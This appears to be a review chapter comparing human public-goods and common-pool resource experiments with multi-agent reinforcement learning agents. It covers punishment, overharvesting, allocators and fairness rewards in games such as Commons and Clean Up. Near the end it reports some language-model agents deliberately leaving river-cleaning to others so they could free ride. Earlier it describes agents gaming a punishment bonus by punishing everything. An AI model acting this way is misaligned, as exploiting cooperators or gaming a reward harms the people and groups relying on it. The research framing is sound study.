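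Two groups of critics replied that the participants were still confused. Wang and colleagues had asked how much a player should contribute to earn the most if the others contributed 30 in total, and at most 4 percent got this wrong. But in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out that 74 percent of participants in the second experiment failed the older question about whether the best contribution depends on what the others contribute. They suggest that some people may believe their own choice can influence the others within the same round.

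Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that no comparison group received the usual, shorter instructions, so the experiment cannot show that the training reduced confusion. They also note that participants still contributed substantial amounts to computers. Wang and colleagues attribute those contributions to social norms, which people might follow out of habit even when nobody benefits. In *Reply to Strømland et al.*, they argue that experimenters should minimize confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

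*Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) also provides evidence against a pure learning account. It compared the standard game with a version that gave players little information, and found that simple learning could not produce the pattern of contributions that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators. People's willingness to match others may also weaken with experience. *The stability of conditional cooperation* (2020) concludes that changing beliefs about the other players cannot explain the whole decline.

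Neither explanation seems sufficient alone. Confusion does not easily explain why people contributed more to humans than to computers after the same training, and fairness does not explain why redundant information about earnings speeds up the decline. How much each explains is unsettled. Some of the cooperation in early rounds is a mistake that people correct with experience, so a learning agent that free rides after long training has not necessarily failed at something people do well.

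### Inferring motives from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates what reward would make observed behaviour sensible, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it. Hausladen and colleagues applied the inverse method to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in games of 7 to 30 rounds.

They first sorted players by the shape of their contributions over time, so someone who contributed fully and stopped abruptly in round 3 could be in the same category as someone who did so in round 7. They then modelled each player as a Q-learner who moves between two hidden "intentions", to cooperate and to defect, each with its own reward.

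Some players free rode throughout and others contributed throughout. One category started close to full contributions and then stopped for good, which resembles grim trigger, and another cut back mostly towards the end. The researchers call a further 21 percent of players "Switchers". In the ten-round games, these players had about an even chance of changing intention after each round. Their contributions correlated only weakly with what the others did (0.14, compared with 0.41 for everyone else).

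Neither simple conditional cooperation nor simple learning explains switchers well, since conditional cooperators should follow the others more closely and people who are steadily learning that contributing is costly should not keep returning to it. Switchers made up 41 percent of players in seven-round games and none in thirty-round games, which could mean that people settle on a strategy when they have time to learn. But the data came from many different experiments, so the length of the game may not be the cause. The categories are also loose, since more than a quarter of players in the ten-round games were closer to a different category than to their own.

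The analysis cannot show why people contribute. Someone who contributes out of kindness and someone who contributes by mistake can make the same choices, and the method would then infer the same reward for both.

### Paying to punish

In 2000, Fehr and Gächter added a second stage to the public goods game, in which players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Players punished free riders, and contributions did not decline. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a game of this kind with 1,120 students in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. Each group of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. After seeing the contributions, a player could spend up to 10 points on punishing each of the others, and every point spent took 3 points from the target. Players were not told who had punished them.

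A player who free rides on three full contributors earns 44 points instead of 32, a gain of 12. To make free riding unprofitable, the contributors need to spend 5 points between them, which takes 15 from the free rider and lowers the group's total by 20. If the free rider then contributes fully, the group earns 12 more points in each later round, so punishment leaves the group better off only if the change lasts at least two rounds.

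With punishment, contributions stopped falling in all 16 cities, but their averages ranged from 29 to 90 percent of the endowment. Without punishment, the averages ranged from 24.5 to 57.5 percent. People punished free riders to a broadly similar degree in every city. The cities differed much more in how often people punished those who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. This was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, while in Muscat and Athens some players punished high contributors about as harshly as free riders.

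Revenge partly explains antisocial punishment. Across all the cities, people punished contributors more if they themselves had been punished more in the previous round. They could not see who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against behaviour such as tax evasion.

Antisocial punishment also weakened the effect of punishment on free riders. In most cities, low contributors gave more after being punished, but the increase was much smaller where antisocial punishment was common (a correlation of −0.87 across the 16 cities). This may be because free riders have less reason to start contributing if contributors are punished too, or because people in some places feel less ashamed when others punish them. Much of the earlier research came from places where antisocial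 punishment is rare, so it gave too favourable a picture of punishment.

Punishment can raise contributions without making a group richer, because both the punisher and the person punished lose points. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43 percent improvement to a 44 percent loss.

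Whether players could communicate was the best predictor of that effect, roughly three times as important as any other feature, according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026). The next best was whether players had to opt in to contributing or opt out of it. The number of rounds also mattered, but the size of the benefit from longer games depended on whether the group could communicate.

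### Why a selfish learner does not punish

Punishment is itself a public good, because the punisher pays for it and everyone gains if the free rider reforms. Suppose that spending one point on punishment leads the target to contribute k more points over the remaining rounds. The punisher gets 0.4k back, so a selfish player gains by punishing only if k is above 2.5. The target's three groupmates together get 1.2k back, so they gain as a group if k is above 0.83. When k is between these two values, all three would be better off if each punished than if none did, but each would do better still by leaving the punishment to the other two.

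Early in training, a learning agent's k is close to zero because the agent has not yet learned to connect punishment with its own contributions. Punishing an untrained free rider therefore lowers the punisher's reward and brings nothing in return. The punisher learns to stop, and free riders then have no punishment to learn from. Reciprocity fails to develop in the prisoner's dilemma for the same reason.

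Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, gave independent actor–critic learners an extra action for punishing others. In Coins, a game in which two players collect coloured coins, the agents never learned to punish effectively and kept taking each other's coins. The researchers also trained a separate punishment network to raise the group's total reward. This failed in Coins too, even though that training objective removed any selfish reason to avoid punishing. Deciding whom to punish and when is therefore itself hard to learn.

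### Agents with a reason to punish

One remedy is to reward agents for punishing. Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues built agents that see every punishment any agent gives, learn from these to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and receive an extra reward for punishing in line with the group. Norms emerged among these agents, but the extra reward is the same whether or not the norm is useful.

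Rewarding agents for punishing went badly wrong in Tang and colleagues' version of Coins. Both agents ended up punishing everything the other did to earn that reward, and neither learned to collect coins. Such rewards give agents a motive to punish, but they can also make punishing the task in place of the original one.

In Tang and colleagues' own method, a fixed rule rather than the agent's policy determines when to punish. Each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would reduce its own reward the most. If the network gives an action a higher-than-chance probability, the agent treats that action as a defection. The rule then imposes a fine in proportion to the action's predicted harm. The probability of punishment also depends on whether past fines reduced defections. If they failed to do so in three of ten earlier periods, for example, the agent punishes the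 next defection with a probability of only 0.7.

The researchers worked out how large the fine must be in a public goods game with five players. Each either keeps 1 point or contributes it, and the pot triples before the players share it equally. A contributor gets 0.6 back and so loses 0.4. If each of the four others fines a free rider by δ (here the size of the fine, not the continuation probability), contributing pays whenever

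4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1.

In practice, the agents needed somewhat larger fines. At δ = 0.3 or more, all of them learned to cooperate, no matter how many points the punisher lost by punishing, within the range tested. At δ = 0.2, they cooperated only if the punisher lost little. The main experiments used a fine of 0.7, so a free rider who saved 0.4 points could lose 2.8.

The condition omits the cost of punishing because the rule makes agents pay it whether or not they contribute. The proof shows that agents will contribute once every agent reliably punishes free riders. It does not solve the problem of who will punish, because a selfish agent that could choose would save the cost by leaving punishment to the others.

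The method also worked in four simulated worlds. The table shows the group's total reward with the full method, with an untrained network for detecting defections, and with a rule that punishes every detected defection, whether or not punishment has been working.

| | Full method | Untrained detector | Always punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
| Clearing snow | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
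| Hunting stags | 19.0 | 0.01 | 19.0 |
| Foraging for berries | 439 | 61 | 439 |

The detector accounts for nearly all of the gain. Adjusting the probability of punishment makes almost no difference when the agents train together, because they soon stop defecting and there is little left to punish. The adjustment does help against opponents that always defect, because the agent learns to stop wasting points on punishing them.

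### What punishment needs in people and in agents

Punishment has to fall on free riders, but people and agents can punish the wrong players, for different reasons. People can see who contributed least, but some of them punish contributors anyway, often in revenge. The agents in Tang and colleagues' experiments have no such motive, but they must learn what counts as defection. Their detector flags actions that harm the punisher, which works in a public goods game because free riding harms everyone else. In a game where an action harms one agent but helps the rest, the same detector would lead the harmed agent to punish whoever took that action.

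People also respond to disapproval that doesn't reduce their payoffs, at least for a while. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* attributes disapproval's weaker long-term effect to learning, since people should come to ignore signals that don't affect their payoffs. An agent that learns only from its own reward has no reason to avoid disapproval even at first, unless the disapproval predicts a change in that reward.

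Studies of people and studies of reinforcement learners measure success differently. Alsobay and colleagues subtract the cost of punishment from people's earnings, which in some conditions produces a net loss despite higher contributions. Tang and colleagues report the reward from the game itself, without subtracting fines or the cost of imposing them. The two measures should differ little for agents that have learned to cooperate, because they seldom punish. The gap could be large during training, and people in a ten-round experiment are still learning too.

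Agents can also need practice at enforcing rules. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied agents that had to learn both to obey rules and to enforce them. Adding a "silly rule" against something harmless left the population better off, because the agents got more practice at enforcement and so became better at enforcing the rule that mattered.

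People also learn to enforce useless rules, sometimes with worse results. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes an experiment with a game in which contributing was inefficient for the group, and punishment helped keep the wasteful norm in place. A silly rule can help if obeying it does little harm and there is an important rule still to learn, but when a rule wastes the group's resources, better enforcement increases the loss.

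## Harvesting a shared resource

Economists call a shared fishery, forest or pasture a common-pool resource. It is hard to keep anyone out, and what one user takes is no longer available to the others. Users decide how much to take, whereas players in a public goods game decide how much to contribute. In simulated harvests, learning agents strip the resource bare, and so do people who cannot talk to one another. The agents partly recover by driving each other away, while people do much better once they can discuss what to do.

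### Fighting over fruit and hunting in pairs

Leibo and colleagues studied sequential social dilemmas in two simulated worlds. In Gathering, two agents collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a fixed time. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but the shooter has all the apples to itself while the rival is gone. The researchers measured aggression by how often agents fired while both were in play.

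After training, agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit kept the rival out for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful. If apples grew back fast enough, one agent could not have collected them all even with its rival gone, so it had no reason to attack. Most settings that counted as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does.

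In the other world, Wolfpack, two agents called "wolves" hunt a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the reward distance was greater. Either they met first and then hunted, or the wolf that found the prey waited for its partner.

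Larger neural networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, aiming at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting with a partner takes more skill than hunting alone. Both games contained prisoner's dilemmas, so one could not have predicted the difference from their payoffs alone.

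More patient agents, those with a higher discount factor γ, also defected more in both of these worlds, even though a high γ makes cooperation possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, this is probably because spending time aiming an attack now lets an agent collect more apples later.

Agents in Gathering cannot destroy the resource, because each apple returns on schedule however many they take. They can only fight over it.

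### Fruit that may not grow back

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) added the danger of overharvesting. In its Commons Game, an apple's chance of growing back depends on how many uncollected apples remain within two squares of it. The table gives the paper's regrowth probabilities and the average wait each implies if the number of nearby apples stays the same.

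| Apples left nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| None | 0 | Never |

If an agent takes the last apple in a patch, no more grow there until the episode ends after 1,000 steps and the map resets. An agent alone on a small map learned to avoid this and came close to the best possible harvesting policy. A group has a harder problem, because when one agent leaves an apple to help the patch regrow, another can take it.

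The agents were independent deep Q-networks. Since an individual's reward says little about the state of the group, Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures:

- **Efficiency** is the total reward that all agents collect, divided by the length of the episode.
- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. It is 1 if everyone collects the same amount and 1/12 if one of twelve agents collects everything.
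- **Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps scores about 500, while a steady harvest that exhausts the map in 200 steps scores about 100.
- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play at any moment. Here one hit from the beam is enough to remove an agent for 25 steps.

Learning went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered more or less at random and apples stayed plentiful. They soon stopped firing the beam because it brought them no benefit. Then they became good at harvesting, and the resource collapsed. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they acted at random. Nothing was left to regrow about halfway through an episode.

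From about episode 1,500, the agents learned that they benefited from removing a competitor when apples were scarce. They gradually began doing so when apples were more plentiful too. Peace fell steadily, but efficiency and sustainability recovered and ended slightly above their original levels, because with fewer agents harvesting at once, the apples had time to grow back. Keeping three of the twelve agents out of play for a whole episode takes 120 beam hits, so this recovery depended on constant fighting. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents frequently exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

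Conservation was a side effect of each agent's attempt to get more for itself, not the result of an agreement to harvest less. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam whatever the others did, so in equilibrium every agent uses it. However, the group as a whole earned most when seven agents did not use the beam.

Exclusion was more orderly when only one agent in twelve had the beam. That agent took over part of the map, kept the others out and harvested its territory sustainably, while the others exhausted most of the remaining map. It moved less than they did and collected more. People also often divided up the resource in an earlier experiment by Marco Janssen and Elinor Ostrom, and some lobster fisheries have similar territories.

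Territories also made the agents less equal. When all twelve had the beam, results were more unequal on maps whose walls left a single entrance to each region, because an agent could easily defend such a region. The first agent to learn to do this gained a large advantage. The advantage eventually faded when the regions were equally productive but lasted when one region had denser and faster-growing apples. On maps with more entrances or no inner walls, learning first brought no lasting advantage.

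### What people do when they can talk

The human experiments behind this work began with a simpler game, in which overuse in one round did not damage the resource in the next. In each round, every player divided 10 or 25 tokens between the common resource and an outside option with a fixed return. The more tokens the group put into the resource, the less it returned per token. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) used this game to test whether groups could manage a common resource by talking, by fining each other or by doing both. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) summarized the results.

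The table shows how much of the maximum possible return the groups obtained.

| | 10 tokens | 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | 37% | −3% |
| Discussion before every round | Nearly 100% | 62% |
| Fines only | – | 39% |
| One discussion, then fines | – | 85% |

These figures do not subtract the cost of fining. Subtracting it leaves 69 percent for groups that had one discussion and eliminates the gain for groups that had only fines.

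Players who could not talk to each other said they followed simple rules, such as investing more in the resource if it had paid better than the outside option in the last round, and less if it had paid worse. Total use therefore rose until returns collapsed, then fell and rose again. Ostrom reports that Peter Deadman programmed artificial agents with such rules in 1997 and found the same cycles and similar average returns.

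Discussion worked even though nothing enforced the agreements. Players met face to face, then returned to their terminals, chose anonymously and learned only the group's total. With 10 tokens, they took more than agreed on just 19 of 368 occasions, or 5 percent. With 25 tokens, the rate was 13 percent. Players who broke an agreement often went back to it after a scolding addressed to nobody in particular, such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon".

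Players were willing to pay to fine one another, especially when fining was cheap and the fines were large. They mostly fined people who had overused the resource, but a few fines looked like blind revenge by players who had been fined themselves.

In a further experiment, six groups of experienced players could decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four groups adopted an agreement and then obtained 93 percent of the maximum, while the other two obtained 56 percent. Groups that can agree may already be more cooperative, so the agreement may explain only part of this difference.

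### Real-time harvesting

*Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment much closer to the Commons Game. In groups of five, participants moved figures around a 29-by-29 grid and collected tokens worth 2 cents each. Tokens regrew faster where more remained. The grid started with 210 tokens, and a group could collect about 665 in a four-minute period if it kept the grid half full and cleared it only at the end.

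The 165 participants played six periods. In either the first three or the last three, a group could chat by text before harvesting, punish during the harvest, or do both. Punishing cost one token and took two from the target. In the other three periods, groups could do neither.

Groups that began without chat or punishment exhausted the resource in about 90 seconds, leaving nothing to harvest for the rest of the period. They exhausted it even faster in the second and third periods, so experience led to worse results at first, as it did for the agents.

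Chatting added about 92 tokens to a group's harvest, plus 17 for each period in which the group had been able to chat. By these estimates, a group that had collected 269 tokens in its third silent period would collect 407 in its first period with chat and 442 in its third. Many groups agreed to leave the tokens alone for a set time so that they could multiply. Even after chat ended, groups that had talked in the first three periods collected far more in the last three than groups that had never talked.

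Punishment without communication had no statistically significant effect on the harvest (an estimated 4 tokens), and groups that gained the power to punish halfway through the session collected less than before. Janssen and colleagues suggest that the punishment was hard to interpret, since a player who lost two tokens could not tell whether the offence was harvesting too fast, in the wrong place or too much. Punished players slowed down if the group could chat, but without chat they behaved no differently from anyone else. Many players also held back from punishing because they feared retaliation.

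Punishment may have harmed groups even when they could also chat. Groups that punished collected less once they could no longer chat or punish, while groups that had been able to punish but never did showed no such drop. However, the groups chose whether to punish, and those with weaker agreements may have punished more, which could also explain the drop.

These results contrast with those from linear public goods games in which costly punishment raises contributions. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, tested punishment in a game with nonlinear returns, which are usual for natural resources. Punishment did not increase cooperation or the yield.

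### An allocator trained on people

Reinforcement learning can also help people share a resource. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, trained a program to decide how much each person receives. Four players share a pool of 200 units. In each round the program gives every player some of the pool, and each player decides how much to keep and how much to return. Returned units grow by 40 percent, but the pool cannot exceed 200 units or recover once it is empty.

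Suppose the allocator divides the whole pool equally among the four players, 50 units each. The pool stays full if everyone returns 1/1.4 of their share, or 35.7 units, and keeps 14.3. A player who keeps all 50 immediately gains an extra 35.7 units. If that player does this every round and the other three return the same fraction as before, the pool shrinks by a quarter each round.

The researchers first recorded people playing under simple allocation rules and trained neural networks to imitate the players. They then trained the allocator on these simulated players, with their combined earnings as its reward. Finally, 160 new groups of people played 40 rounds each, under either the trained allocator or one of three fixed rules. People in these groups could not talk to or punish one another.

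Equal shares usually led to collapse, and only 5 percent of those games lasted to the end. When each player's share was proportional to what they had just returned, 60 percent of games lasted to the end, but never with all four players. A player who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, so they had nothing to return and were permanently excluded, as under grim trigger. With a half-and-half mixture of the rules, 30 percent of games lasted to the end.

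The trained allocator kept 65 percent of games going, more than half of them with all four players. Earnings were about 150 percent higher than under the proportional rule, and their Gini coefficient was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. The allocator typically cut off a player who returned nothing for one to five rounds and then made a generous offer to bring the player back. It was also stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full.

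Koster and colleagues turned this pattern into a rule they could explain to players. It mixes equal and proportional shares, giving equal shares a weight of (R/200)²², where R is the size of the pool. At 190 units the weight is about one third, and at 150 it is almost zero. People earned as much under this rule as under the trained allocator, with less inequality. They later earned slightly more under a retrained allocator, but preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand. The comparison favoured the rule, however, because its players were told how it worked, while the allocator's players were told only its objective.

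The allocator solves an easier problem than the players in the other experiments faced, because it controls who gets what, nobody can take from the pool on their own, and its own reward is the group's total. The experiment shows that people can sustain a resource without talking if a central authority sets good quotas, but not how selfish harvesters could create such an authority.

### What explains the gap

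Perolat and colleagues modelled their Commons Game on the real-time experiment of Janssen and colleagues, so the two are closely matched. Both have a grid, several harvesters and a resource that regrows faster where more of it remains. The agents practised for thousands of episodes and the people for six periods. Without talk or sanctions, both agents and people usually exhaust the resource, so their outcomes differ little under those conditions.

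The two games differ mainly in their sanctions. People who are fined can keep harvesting, so a fine protects the resource only if it changes their behaviour. The agents' beam removes a harvester from the map for 25 steps, which reduces harvesting even if the target learns nothing. This may be why punishment without explanation helped the agents but not the people. None of these studies tested this idea by giving people a beam or agents a system of fines.

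Talking best explains why people can do so much better than they do in silence. It raised returns from 37 percent to nearly 100 percent in Ostrom and colleagues' game, and a better understanding of regrowth cannot explain that gain because nothing regrew between rounds. A failure to understand regrowth does not explain the agents' collapse either, since a single agent learned to harvest sustainably when it had the resource to itself. That result also counts against poor planning as the cause, because the agent learned to preserve the resource even though its discount factor of 0.99 made an apple 500 steps away worth less than 1 percent of an apple now.

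People's understanding of the situation affects how well they manage a shared resource, and talking probably helps partly by improving that understanding. The real-time groups used their chats to work out when and where to harvest. *How experience affects sustainable behavior when sharing a common pool resource* (2026) reports that most people struggled to learn sustainable harvesting even when their partners were willing to cooperate, partly because they had trouble learning how the resource and the other players would respond.

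Giving the agents a chat channel would probably not close the gap. An agent can promise to leave the apples alone without giving anything up, and if it learns only from its own harvest, it has no reason to keep the promise once breaking it would increase that harvest. Most of the people in Ostrom and colleagues' experiments kept their promises, even though they could have cheated anonymously.

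## Cleaning a shared river with fairness, reputation and anonymity

An agent that learns only from its own harvest has little reason to look after a shared resource when a rival can take whatever it leaves. Some researchers have therefore changed the rewards to penalize an agent for getting ahead of the others or for doing less than its share of the work. They have tested most of these rewards in a game called Clean Up, which people have also played.

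### The river and the orchard

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) introduced the game in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Five agents move around a grid with an orchard and a river in separate places. They earn points only by eating apples, which are worth 1 point each. New waste appears in the river on about half of all time steps. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and they stop growing when it covers 40 percent of the river.

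An agent can clear waste with a short-range beam, but it has to leave the orchard to do so and cannot eat while it cleans. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and starts with the river slightly too dirty for any apples to grow. Agents can also fine each other, which takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target.

### Why selfish learners leave the river dirty

Independent learners failed to keep the river clean in Hughes and colleagues' experiment. Every agent earns more by staying in the orchard if enough of the others are cleaning.

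Agents also have trouble discovering that cleaning is useful. When the river is very dirty, a little cleaning produces no apples, so an agent exploring at random sees no benefit. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) reports that in the default version of the game, waste builds up faster than one agent can clear it. While tuning their learning algorithm, the researchers capped the pollution so that any cleaning would make some apples grow.

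Selfish agents do learn to clean in a smaller group. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained selfish pairs, and in every trial one agent cleaned while the other relied on its work. The cleaner got only about a sixth of the apples, but that was better than none. Clean Up therefore resembles Chicken more than the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent can gain by cleaning if nobody else will. Poor exploration, as well as the temptation to free ride, probably contributed to the failure of five selfish learners.

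Better exploration would not remove that temptation. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), language models played a version of Clean Up over several trials. They cleaned actively at first, so they did not need to discover cleaning by chance. But GPT-6-Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and some others cleaned less in later trials and earned less, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning. After a successful trial, some agents explicitly decided to leave the cleaning to others.

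### Guilt and envy as rewards

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model in which people dislike unequal outcomes, both when they are behind and when they are ahead. Hughes and colleagues adapted it for agents that earn points at different moments. Each agent i has a running total e of recent rewards, which fades over time, and its reward at each step is

u = r − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0).

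Here r is the points the agent has just earned, N is the number of players, and each sum runs over the other players j. The α term penalizes the agent for being behind, and the β term penalizes it for being ahead. The researchers loosely call these envy and guilt. They tested the two terms separately and got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Suppose the five running totals are 12, 8, 8, 2 and 0. The leader is ahead of the others by 4, 4, 10 and 12, a total of 30. If it has the guilt term, it loses 0.05/4 × 30 = 0.375 points on that step. The player with 0 is also behind the others by a total of 30, and with the envy term it would lose 5/4 × 30 = 37.5 points.

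The guilt penalty is tiny compared with the envy penalty, but it applies on every step until the gap closes. If running totals fade by 5 percent per step, an agent that eats one apple while nobody else eats loses 0.05 points, then 0.0475, and so on. These losses add up to 1 point, which cancels the value of the apple. The agent can avoid them by eating less or by helping the others eat more, which it can do by cleaning the river.

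Envy gives an agent a reason to fine others. An envious agent loses 12.5 points per step when another player is 10 points ahead. It can erase that lead by giving up 1 point to fine the player, so it benefits immediately.

### Guilt for cleaning, envy for harvesting

The researchers also tested both terms in Harvest, a game similar to Perolat and colleagues' Commons Game. In both games, apples regrow only if other apples remain nearby, but agents in Harvest fine their rivals instead of removing them. Selfish agents overharvested here too, even though they could fine each other.

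| | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilt** | Large gain, with two of the five agents doing much of the cleaning | Small gain |
| **Envy** | No gain | Large gain in sustainability, but heavy losses to fines |

Guilt suits Clean Up because cleaning reliably feeds the others and so closes the gap in rewards. In Harvest, leaving an apple alone may or may not help anyone soon, so guilt gives a noisy signal. Envy works in Harvest because envious agents fine those that take too much, as they take it. In Clean Up, a fine may drive a free rider out of the orchard, but it doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

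A single envious agent among five was enough to protect the apples in Harvest, whereas guilt worked only if a large share of the group had it. A simplified version of the researchers' algebra explains why. Suppose that in the short run a free rider earns d and a cleaner earns a smaller amount c. If a fraction x of a large group cleans, a free rider is ahead of the group average by x(d − c). With a guilt weight of g, free riding is then worth d − gx(d − c), which is less than c only if

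x > 1/g.

At g = 2, guilt makes free riding a worse choice than cleaning only once half the group is already cleaning, so guilt can sustain cooperation but cannot start it. Hughes and colleagues argue that several agents learn to clean early in Clean Up, whereas agents in Harvest learn to overharvest first.

Both terms also shorten the delay between an action and its consequences. An agent that free rides gets its apples immediately, while the damage to the orchard comes later and depends on what everyone else does. The guilt term penalizes the agent as soon as it gets the apples. To test whether this timing mattered, the researchers delayed the guilt reward in Clean Up and the envy reward in Harvest, and the benefit disappeared in both games.

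These agents need to know what everyone else has earned, so Hughes and colleagues showed them each player's running total. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) removes this requirement. Each agent learns a model of its own rewards and uses it to estimate the others' rewards. These estimates could mislead an agent if the others value things differently, so in one test two of the five Clean Up agents valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1.

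### Agents that care to different degrees

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a target for how rewards should be divided. They expressed the division as an angle whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if its reward equals the others' average, and 90° if it gets nothing. An agent loses more reward the further the actual angle is from its target.

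The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table shows the group's total points per episode once learning had settled.

| Targets in the population | Clean Up | Harvest variant |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | −10 | 588 |
| All 45° | 1 | 666 |
| All 90° | 564 | 1,553 |
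| Varied, average 45° | 6 | 764 |
| Varied, average 60° | 319 | 861 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,939 | 1,168 |

The varied population with an average target of 75° did best in Clean Up by a wide margin, and McKee and colleagues credit its diversity. But they trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. The best target may just be somewhat below complete selflessness. They trained both varied and uniform populations at 45°, and neither kept the river clean.

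The failure at 45° also raises doubts about whether fairness is a dependable remedy. Agents that want equal shares earned almost nothing, although they should behave somewhat like agents with both guilt and envy. Wei and colleagues likewise found that inequity-averse pairs collected little more than selfish pairs. One possible reason is that five agents with no apples are already equal, so a dislike of inequality gives them no incentive to start cleaning.

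### When one caring agent is enough

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied a simpler change, in which an agent gives weight a to its partner's reward and 1 − a to its own. Take the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4 for hunting together, 3 for foraging while the partner hunts, 1 if both forage and 0 for hunting alone. A selfish player should hunt if the partner hunts with a probability of at least 1/2. For a player with weight a, the threshold falls to

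p = (1 − 3a)/2.

The threshold is 0.2 at a = 0.2 and zero at a = 1/3, where the player should hunt whatever the partner does. A selfish partner's best reply is then to hunt too, so one caring agent is enough to bring both players to the better outcome, and that agent also earns more points.

The researchers found the same tendency in three grid games, where making one agent care about its partner raised that agent's own reward. But they warn that such games differ from social dilemmas in which an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator.

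In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a caring agent with a above 0.4 always prefers to cooperate, but a selfish partner then defects and earns 5 while the caring agent earns 0. In Chicken, a caring agent would also cooperate and let a selfish partner exploit it, though both would be better off than if neither cooperated. Clean Up has the same structure as Chicken, which helps explain why guilty agents are easy to exploit there.

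### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei and colleagues combined concern for the partner with a dislike of inequality. In a pair, each agent tries to maximise

u = [0.3 × own^ρ + 0.7 × other^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where "own" and "other" are the two agents' total future rewards, discounted as usual. With ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. Lower values penalise unequal splits, and the researchers used ρ = 0.2 in Clean Up. If both agents get 100, u is 100. If the partner gets 200 and the agent nothing, u falls to about 34, and if the agent gets all 200, it falls to 0.5.

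They trained ten pairs with each kind of reward in a harder version of the game, where the cleaning beam failed half the time.

| Reward | Pairs in which both cleaned | Group points per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Own points only | 0 of 10 | 120 |
| Average of both agents' points | 0 of 10 | 180 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 140 |
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 310 |

Agents rewarded for the pair's average cleaned almost as much in total as those with the combined reward, but one agent did all the work and the pair collected 42 percent fewer points. Making agents more altruistic increased cleaning, while making them fairer mainly divided it more evenly. At extreme levels of altruism, the work and the apples were again divided very unequally.

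Pairs are an easy case, since even selfish pairs cleaned the river somewhat. The researchers chose the two weights by trying various settings. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) also studies fairness at different levels of altruism in Clean Up.

### People and agents at the same river

These experiments involved only artificial agents. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 120 participants at University College London play Clean Up in groups of five. Each group played 14 episodes of about two minutes. Participants earned half a penny per point on top of a fixed £15 and, like the agents, could fine each other.

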